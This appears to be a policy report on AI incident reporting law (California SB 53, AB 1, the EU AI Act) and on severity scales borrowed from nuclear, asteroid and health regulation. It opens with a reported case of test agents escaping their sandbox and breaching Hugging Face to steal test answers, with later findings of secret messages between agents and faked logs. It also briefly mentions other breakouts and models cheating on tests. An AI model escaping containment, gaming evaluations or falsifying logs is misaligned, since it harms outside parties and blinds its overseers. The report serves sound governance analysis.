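The definitions had their first serious test in the summer of 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

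Many people assumed that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the event to California. The preliminary requirements of SB 53 are easy to satisfy, since OpenAI trains frontier models and the law covers internal use as well as public release. It is harder to fit the event into one of the law's four kinds of incident.

Theft or tampering requires death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened, but it has the same requirement. Catastrophic harm requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and the breach fell far short of both. The remaining category, deception, has three elements.

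The first element requires that the models used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that this was arguable. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every available means to complete the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

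The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation of their skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so this element was probably met.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI could argue that a breach with limited financial cost and no injuries falls far short of 51 deaths. But the models had just followed two of the law's three pathways, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of their developer's control, and only the size of the harm was missing. The law also gives no baseline for the increase, so a regulator could compare the risk with what OpenAI believed before the test, while the company could compare it with the risk from other models of similar ability.

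The incident has to satisfy every element, so doubts about each one compound. Suppose a lawyer estimated a 70 percent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 percent chance that it would place the behavior outside the designed evaluation, and a 30 percent chance that it would find materially increased risk. If these findings were independent, the chance that OpenAI owed a report would be about 17 percent, even though two of the three elements were probably met.

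State officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. But later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Arnold and Llerena had lacked this evidence of concealment in July, and it makes the deception element considerably easier to satisfy. It is less helpful in deciding whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, which the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still described as unclear in December.

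Under the July 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report. The text required one when loss of control caused financial or property damage, and the breach imposed costs on Hugging Face.

The EU's definition was almost as awkward to apply. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the hack may not have met the definition, because it killed or injured nobody and arguably did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

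In a later case, one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and the company waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. In another, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the American definition. Governments and the public therefore learned about these events largely because companies chose to disclose them or journalists found out.

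### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules. These changes would help companies discover incidents, but would not by themselves make more incidents reportable. Darren Kimura, a chief executive cited in the article, pointed out that competitors may find the cost harder to absorb than OpenAI would.

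In November, Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting alongside other proposals, including state safety standards and emergency shutdown powers. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Earlier that month, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, had treated SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. On that view, a reporting duty fails in its main purpose if it produces no reports about the most discussed incident of the year.

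Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, on December 7. It makes three changes to the definitions and deadlines:

- The harm figure for a catastrophic risk falls from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as reported in Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).
- Critical safety incidents expand to include loss-of-control events like those of the summer.
- Developers have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, and one hour to tell an authority if lives are at imminent risk.

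The incident coverage and the deadlines come from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that AB 1 would treat AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems first. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants to amend it. The legislature can take up AB 1 in January 2027.

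The lower threshold has attracted the most attention, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident on its own. Nobody died or was seriously injured, so the harm met neither a threshold of 50 nor a threshold of one. A lower threshold would help only indirectly, by making it easier to show that catastrophic risk had increased. The wider incident coverage would clearly have required OpenAI to report the incident.

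### How much should companies have to report?

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only when AI has killed more than 50 people, officials will learn little that they would not already know. Reports are most useful when an event reveals a danger before it causes mass harm, or when officials cannot yet tell how serious an event is. But under SB 53, a company does not have to report an event until it has established that there was deception and increased risk. In many cases, only an investigation could establish this, and the government would need the report to begin one.

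Arnold and Llerena add that companies often use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Outsiders cannot observe these models, so they depend on what the developer reports. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because they receive more scrutiny than competitors that keep quiet.

The Office of Emergency Services has defended a narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A broad definition could easily produce more reports than the office can handle, since the law requires it to review every report developers submit. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt to get around a control were reportable, as the July 2025 text might have required, staff could spend their time on thousands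 of trivial cases and miss an important one.

The size of this problem depends on the wording. California's own count of escapes from test environments is in the dozens. If companies had to report only when a model left its test environment or entered someone else's system, an office could review the reports without much trouble, and a company could usually tell within a day whether it had to file one. Arnold and Llerena suggest broader criteria, including events that are unexpected or that reveal advanced capabilities in biology or cybersecurity. These would catch more events, but people could argue over "unexpected" as much as they have over "deceptive".

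The work involved is a more serious objection to the deadlines than to the reports themselves. A few sentences take little time to write, but after one hour, or even 24, engineers still trying to stop an attack may not know what has happened. Arnold and Llerena would allow more time for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, and would accept a bare notice at first if a full report would interfere with the response. AB 1 is much stricter. The Australian case gives some support for fast reporting, since OpenAI later apologized for not sharing preliminary findings until it had finished its own investigation. A short notice within 24 hours and a detailed report some weeks later would probably meet both concerns.

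Wider reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents and have to report more, while a careless competitor will look safer. Fear of blame makes this worse, and the European Commission has tried to reduce it by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies gain nothing by skipping them. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring would help for the same reason.

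The objection that a low threshold distracts from catastrophe applies mainly to AB 1, which sets the threshold at one death or serious injury, a level of harm that many car crashes exceed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also determines which risks large developers must assess in their published safety frameworks and which employee warnings the law protects. If AB 1 keeps this structure, a company would have to plan for single deaths under the same heading as pandemics, and could obscure the pandemics in a long list of smaller risks. Supporters can reply that the early signs of a catastrophe may look like small accidents, and that a model able to kill one person without supervision may be able to kill many.

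That reply supports reporting small events more than it supports calling them catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena would use broad categories for light duties and narrow ones for more demanding duties, which is roughly how the EU separates serious incidents from systemic risks. California could do the same by widening "critical safety incident" and leaving the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at 50, or at another number high enough to count as a disaster.

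### Accepting another government's definition

If AB 1 passes, California's definitions will differ from those in the New York and Illinois laws that followed them. A company might then have to report one event under several definitions and deadlines. SB 53 already contains a clause that could reduce this problem where federal rules are involved.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it does, California treats it as having met the state's reporting duty, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to the state. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California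 law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

This lets two governments use different terms as long as their rules have much the same effect. A federal agency could refer to "major AI security events" without using California's terms. It could even rely on voluntary guidance, which would bind any developer that chose to comply with SB 53 by following it.

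Deciding what counts as equivalent could be difficult. A federal rule might, for example, require reports within 72 hours whenever a model broke into another organization's computers, but apply only to released models. It would set a shorter deadline than SB 53 and cover breaches that hurt nobody, but it would not have applied to the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident. The office would have to decide whether the stricter parts made up for that gap. A change in California law could also make an earlier decision outdated, because a federal rule that matched SB 53 might fall well short of AB 1.

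The office has little to designate so far. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. Congress might also replace state rules instead of working alongside them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

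The clause does not cover reports to other states or foreign governments, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not meet California's requirement. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. With such an agreement, American officials could read an American company's report even if no American law had required the company to write it.

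## Scales of severity and words for likelihood

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face breach fell short of SB 53's threshold. The law's yes-or-no definition puts the breach in the same group as an ordinary software fault, so the office had no way under the law to record that the breach was far more serious. With a graded scale, the office could have placed it at, say, level 3 of 7, compared it with later events at that level, and noticed if events became more severe over time.

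A *severity scale* needs a criterion and an action for each level, and someone whose job is to assign the level. Two officials will rate the same event differently if the criteria are unclear, and nobody has much reason to care about a rating that leads to no action. Nuclear regulators and astronomers have used graded scales since the 1990s, but health agencies relied on a single emergency label until 2025.

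### Nuclear accidents

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency designed it so that governments could quickly tell the public how serious an event was.

| Level | Official name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | An event with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | A breach of a plant's operating limits |
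| 2 | Incident | Loss of backup power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), officials rate an event separately for harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and weakening of *defense in depth*, the layers of protection that stop one failure from becoming an accident. The highest of the three ratings is the event's level. The scale's designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

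An event that harmed nobody can therefore still be rated, based on how many safety layers failed and how bad the accident would have been if all of them had failed. Its rating cannot exceed Level 3, because the event only made an accident more likely. Officials can raise the rating by one level, up to that limit, if several protections failed from the same cause or if the event exposed poor procedures or a poor safety culture.

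For large accidents, the main criterion is the amount of radioactive material that escaped, converted into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. The IAEA chose this over the doses people received because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a terrible accident, and a scale based on doses would make that accident look minor. SB 53 has this weakness because it counts deaths and injuries, so quick hospital treatment could keep a dangerous AI failure below the threshold.

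The accident at Fukushima began on March 11, 2011. On March 18, Japanese authorities gave three of the plant's reactors separate provisional ratings of Level 5. On April 12, they replaced these with a single Level 7 rating for all three. The IAEA (2011) reported that the new rating was based on an estimate of the total release, which Japan's nuclear regulator did not have in March.

Level 7 on the international scale for nuclear accidents begins at a release of "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Two Japanese agencies estimated the Fukushima release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, against 5.2 million for Chernobyl, according to *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from Japan's industry ministry, METI. Both accidents were rated Level 7, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as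 much.

This happened because the scale stops at 7. Suppose Level 7 starts at 50,000 terabecquerels and the tenfold steps continue upward. Level 8 would start at 500,000 and Level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would be at Level 9, and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8 depending on which agency's estimate was right.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compared INES ratings with the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and with a separate measure of radiation released. The ratings matched neither measure consistently. Fukushima accounted for almost 60 percent of the total cost, and its rating would have had to be between 10 and 11 to be consistent with that cost.

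INES was not designed to measure financial cost, so comparing its ratings with cost is a little unfair. The mismatch with radiation is harder to excuse. The IAEA itself warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because reporting practices differ and serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics. To judge whether nuclear power is becoming safer, a regulator needs other data.

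The scale also did poorly at its main job of informing the public, as the title of NucNet's *INES Did Not Play Its Part In Fukushima Daiichi Communications* suggests. A month of Level 5 ratings followed by a jump to 7 looked like either a new disaster or a cover-up, though the plant had not become a hundred times more dangerous. NucNet reports that the IAEA responded by working on extra guidance for severe accidents. Member states also gave the agency a mandate to analyze accidents itself; before that, it had only relayed information from governments. The IAEA later revised the manual, updating the technical data behind the criteria and adding a chapter on public communication. These changes should make ratings more consistent but do not address the problem at the top of the scale.

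The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that countries use the scale voluntarily and should not use it to trigger an emergency response. This was sensible at Fukushima, because the accident's final level depended on an estimate that took a month, and the people living nearby could not wait that long to evacuate.

### Asteroids

The Torino scale rates possible future asteroid and comet impacts on Earth from 0 to 10, combining the chance of an impact with its energy. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, its founding paper, limits the scale to encounters within the next century and requires astronomers to report the date along with the level, so that the public can see how urgent the threat is.

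An astronomer finds the level by looking up the two values on a chart. Energy depends on mass and speed, and doubling an asteroid's diameter multiplies its mass by eight. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen and would cause local, regional and global damage respectively. Lower levels are for collisions that may not happen. Under the official wording, astronomers should give the object critical attention at levels 5 and 6, and international planning is recommended at level 7 (Science News Explores, *Killers from Outer Space*).

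The scale's most public test in twenty years was asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024. A month later, they put the chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 above 1 percent. The asteroid was about 60 meters across and could have released about 8 megatons of energy, enough to destroy a city. Its size and the chance of a collision put it at level 3, which covers collisions that are at least 1 percent likely and would cause localized destruction. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, also issued a formal notification because the chance had passed 1 percent.

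NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025. The estimate for the asteroid Apophis peaked at only 2.7 percent in 2004, but Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale because it was several times wider and could have devastated a region.

Within a week of the peak, 2024 YR4 was at level 0 on the Torino scale. It is normal for an asteroid's estimated probability of impact to rise and then collapse. Early observations leave a wide band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the probability of impact is roughly the share of that band that Earth covers. As more observations narrow the band, Earth covers a larger share of it, until the band no longer includes Earth and the probability falls to almost zero. Astronomers later estimated a chance of about 4 percent that 2024 YR4 would hit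 the Moon, though the Torino scale doesn't cover lunar impacts. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in early 2026 ruled out that impact too.

Critics of the scale have mostly objected that it alarms people about objects that will almost certainly miss. Adler (2005) reports in *Impact risk scale revised* that astronomers changed the wording in 2005, after five years of often controversial warnings. Events at levels 2 to 4 had been described as "meriting concern" and were now described as meriting attention by astronomers. The revised text for level 1 adds that new observations will very likely move the object to level 0 (LSU Law, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*). Richard Binzel, who created the scale, told Rayl (2005) that the new version was meant to be easier to understand and to calm fears of doomsday. The revision left the thresholds much the same.

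Torino levels are also too coarse for research. Any object with less than about one megaton of energy is at level 0, even if it is certain to hit. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 would have been at level 0, but it injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass.

Astronomers therefore use a second scale, the Palermo scale, among themselves. It compares an object's chance of impact with the background chance that something at least as energetic will hit Earth before the same date:

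Palermo value = log₁₀ [ p ÷ (f × T) ]

Here p is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until it, and f is the background rate of impacts per year, which is about 0.03 × E^(−0.8) for an energy of E megatons. When the risk from 2024 YR4 peaked, f was about 0.0057 and T about 7.9 years, so the background chance was about 4.5 percent. Dividing the asteroid's 3.1 percent chance of impact by 4.5 percent gives about 0.7, and the logarithm of that is about −0.2. Even then, the asteroid was slightly less likely to hit Earth than some unknown object of similar energy.

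Nobody could do this calculation for AI, because there is no measured background rate of AI catastrophes. But two features of the asteroid system would carry over to AI. First, the people who assign the level have no stake in the result, whereas under INES a government rates its own accidents. Second, astronomers publish a level while they are still uncertain, and routinely explain that it will probably fall.

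### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), use questions instead of levels. Four diseases skip the questions, and a government must report even one case of them: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials go through WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*:

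1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to the Council of the EU's copy of the regulations. Otherwise, it waits and reassesses when it knows more.

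If a few dozen cases of pneumonia with no known cause appear in a city with a large airport, doctors may not know for weeks whether the disease is serious. But the government has to report the cases immediately because the disease is unusual and could spread abroad.

A rule that requires any two answers is much more sensitive than SB 53's definition of deception, which requires every element. In the earlier illustration, the chance that OpenAI owed a report was about 17 percent. If any two of the three elements had been enough, the same estimates would have given 67 percent. California could adopt the any-two rule without changing the elements themselves.

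After notification, WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency, having heard from a committee of experts. Until 2025 the only label available was "public health emergency of international concern." The director-general applied it to both polio in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, so governments could infer little from it about how large an emergency was.

The single label may also have delayed the COVID-19 declaration. The committee's members were divided when they met on January 22 and 23, 2020. Several thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the label's "restrictive and binary nature." The director-general declared one on January 30. In March he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that attracted far more attention but had no legal meaning in the regulations.

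Member states responded with amendments, which they agreed on June 1, 2024. WHO (2024) formally notified governments of them that September, and they took effect for most countries a year later. They add a higher tier, the *pandemic emergency*. An event qualifies if it is already an international emergency caused by a communicable disease and also meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
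- it exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of their health systems;
- it causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption;
- it requires rapid, fair and closer international action by whole governments and societies.

The first three conditions cover high risk as well as actual harm, so the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals overflow. The tier may also come to affect vaccine supply. Under the Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025, vaccine makers that join a planned sharing system would offer WHO a portion of their output during a pandemic emergency.

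The reform only partly addresses the criticism. In January 2020 the committee needed a level below a full emergency, but the amendments added one above it. Negotiators considered an early alert for events that did not yet qualify as emergencies but left it out, so a divided committee would face much the same choice today.

### The OECD's terms for AI

The OECD has done the most to give governments a common vocabulary for AI events. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or legally protected rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event, such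 as a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

| Size of the harm | It happened | It could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm of a listed kind | AI incident | AI hazard |
| Death, or serious harm of a listed kind | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption that may test or exceed a society's capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

As the last column shows, the scale is coarser for potential harm. A near miss that could have killed one patient and one that could have caused a pandemic both count as serious hazards. This lack of detail is a particular problem for catastrophic risks, because regulators hope they will only ever have near misses to study.

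The terms also do not form a single scale of severity. A chatbot that damages someone's reputation has caused an incident, but most regulators would worry more about a model that helps a stranger get most of the way to a weapon, even though that is a serious hazard and not an incident.

Perset and Aranda leave each government to decide what "serious" means, so two countries can use the same word for different events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident, whereas the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor counts it as a hazard. Adding their totals would mix two definitions.

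*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a reporting form with 29 questions, selected from 88 candidates in four existing systems. Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The possible answers to the severity question are the five OECD terms and "other."

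The form's question about the number of deaths, injuries or dollars lost is optional. This keeps the form short and lets people report events before the losses are clear, but an official in another country may read that an event was "serious" without any figures to check that against. Making the figures mandatory once they are known would fix much of this problem with little extra work.

### Graded scales proposed for AI

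Some researchers have tried to define the levels with numbers. MIT's AI Incident Tracker scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the scores are not equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm are each high within their own category, but the two harms are not necessarily equally severe.

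Averaging the scores is unreliable. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes 1,498 incidents from the tracker, treats the levels only as a ranking, because the labels don't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. On a tenfold scale like INES, one Level 5 event would outweigh a thousand Level 1 events, but the average level of all these events would be barely above 1.

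The top of these scales is very high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines level 5 for physical harm as more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, and level 5 for financial loss as $100 billion or more. SB 53's "catastrophic" threshold of $1 billion is a hundredth of that financial threshold. A regulator that borrowed the scale would have to rename either level 5 or the SB 53 threshold.

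Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether such a scale picks out the right events in practice. They designed a sequence of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten cases. The method classified five as "escalate," two as "alert" and three as "discard." It handled sudden, severe events well. For example, it immediately escalated a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

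The scale worked less well for harms that build up. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3, so a system that rates incidents one at a time would never trigger a response. Gomez and colleagues group incidents with the same root cause and rate the group as a whole, a method they took from EU rules on computer failures at banks.

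The researchers' account of this case is not entirely consistent. They report that the grouped images passed the severity test, which requires level 4 or 5. But they also report that, under the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. The scale has no rule for combining categories, so the researchers seem to have escalated the case because they judged the harm to be severe. They were probably right, but another team following the written scale could have discarded the case.

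Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that counts as an incident, an incident is always under way. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators set a normal rate and respond when the actual rate rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require companies to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do.

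*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 proposal, instead bases its three severity classes on the response. In the lowest, operators watch an AI system more closely or isolate it. In the middle class, authorities cut off networks and computing power. In the highest, if an AI is deliberately resisting control, they shut down power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent human extinction or something comparable.

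This scale ties actions to levels more tightly than any other here, so mistakes would do the most harm. An astronomer who wrongly puts an asteroid at level 3 causes some bad headlines, but an official who wrongly assigned the highest class on this scale could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. Before adopting the scale, a government would need to settle who may assign that class, on what evidence, and who can reverse the decision.

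### Rating an event that has hurt nobody

Deaths and dollars cannot rank an event that reveals a danger before anyone is hurt, so the proposals use several substitutes.

Gomez and colleagues rely mainly on the type of event to decide when to escalate. Helping someone toward a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model all trigger escalation immediately, much like a single case of smallpox. A developer can observe these events but often cannot observe the harm that follows, because it happens elsewhere. Under this test, the Hugging Face breach would have triggered escalation as a loss of control, with no need to settle how much damage it did.

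For other near misses, they ask whether the event revealed a weakness that also affects other systems or countries. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but criminals could have raised it to 4 or 5, so the result was an alert.

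*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue aims of their own, scores novelty separately from consequences. An incident that caused no harm needing a response can still score highly for novelty if it challenges what researchers believed about how such behavior arises. Novelty scores are useful for choosing what to study but are a poor measure of danger, because the tenth model to escape its test environment is less novel than the first and may well be more capable.

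*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Persistence is a useful criterion because engineers can often judge it early. A misbehaving agent that they can stop by ending one process is a very different problem from one that has copied itself to machines they can't reach.

INES has the most developed method, in which assessors estimate the worst plausible outcome and count the protections that were still working. For the Hugging Face breach, an assessor would note that the isolated environment had failed, that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and that faked logs had weakened its monitoring. The assessor would then ask which protections still kept the agents from reaching a more dangerous target, such as a hospital network.

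The amount of radioactive material in a reactor limits how bad an accident can be, and nuclear engineers know roughly what that amount is. They also design safety layers to fail independently. With a new AI model, nobody knows the worst it could do, and a model capable enough to defeat one control may defeat the next in the same way. An AI version of the scale would have to count several software controls as one layer unless the developer could show that they were independent.

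A scale for AI incidents would also be better with two published numbers, one for the harm done and one for the harm that could have followed. INES combines both in one figure by capping potential harm at Level 3, which works because the public already knows what a reactor accident looks like. Officials would learn much more from an AI breach rated "harm 1, potential 5" than from one rated a single 3.

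### Words for likelihood

Risk depends on likelihood as well as severity, and official documents usually express likelihood in words. SB 53 requires companies to assess risks that are "foreseeable and material," and a company's safety report might call a disaster "unlikely" or "remote." Readers can interpret such words very differently.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, deals with this by giving each term a range:

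| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely." By convention, authors choose the narrowest term the evidence supports.

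The IPCC expresses *confidence* separately from likelihood, on five levels from very low to very high. Its assessors combine a rating of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with a rating of the agreement among studies (low, medium or high). Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, while a guess that a new technology has a 50 percent chance of causing harm might deserve very low confidence. The panel's guidance generally reserves the likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk would not meet that standard, which is a reason to state how weak the evidence is along with any number.

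Defining words for likelihood did not make readers understand them. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the official definitions, and others read versions with the numerical range printed beside the term.

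Readers interpreted the terms as less extreme than their definitions, taking "very likely" to mean well under 90 percent and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10 percent. Giving readers the definitions did little to correct this, but putting the numbers in the sentence itself helped considerably. In a later study of American adults, Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations also varied with people's politics and views on climate change, but adding the numbers helped regardless of those views.

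The same pattern appears in other languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. About a quarter of readers' estimates fell within the official range when the definitions were in a separate table, compared with about two-fifths when the range was in the sentence itself. Including the range adds only a few characters, though most estimates still fell outside it. The IPCC has mostly kept its definitions in footnotes.

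For catastrophic risks, the misreading matters most at the low end. An official who reads "very unlikely" as 25 percent may demand a ban, while a colleague who reads it as one in a million does nothing, and neither will realize they disagree about the number. Even the official ranges are too wide at this end. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in 100 and one in a million. When the estimated risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, an impact with Earth would have been "extremely unlikely", a phrase few people would associate with an international warning. A company reporting on a possible disaster should write "about 1 in 1,000" if it has grounds for a figure, and give the range if it is unsure.

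## Thresholds that decide who must comply

A company can rarely put a number on the probability of a disaster before it has built and tested its model, but some duties, such as guarding the model against theft during training, have to start earlier. Legislators therefore tie duties to a measurable proxy for the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from banking, where American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny. Nobody can measure in advance how far a bank's failure would spread, but regulators can check the size of its assets in its accounts.

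A good threshold meets four criteria: companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them, it is easy to measure, it is hard to game, and it closely tracks harm. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has criteria much like the first three. Officials who review the law's definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law has no separate criterion for how well a threshold tracks harm.

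| Measure | Known in advance? | Cheap to measure? | Hard to game? | Tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Only if outsiders can check it | Loosely |
| Measured capability | No | No | Only if outsiders can repeat the tests | Closely |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Weakly |
| Research spending | Mostly | Fairly | Less so than revenue | Loosely |
| Number of users | No | Not for models anyone can download | Fairly | Only for some harms |

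Most AI laws use computation thresholds to decide which models they cover, and some also use financial thresholds to spare smaller companies the heaviest duties. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would lower California's computation threshold to 10^25 operations and replace the revenue test with one based on research spending. SB 27, a second California bill from December 2026, would slow AI research at the largest developers.

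| Law | Model threshold (operations) | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| AB 1, proposed | 10^25 | $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, for the heaviest duties |
| SB 27, proposed | 10^25 | $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development |

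### Training computation

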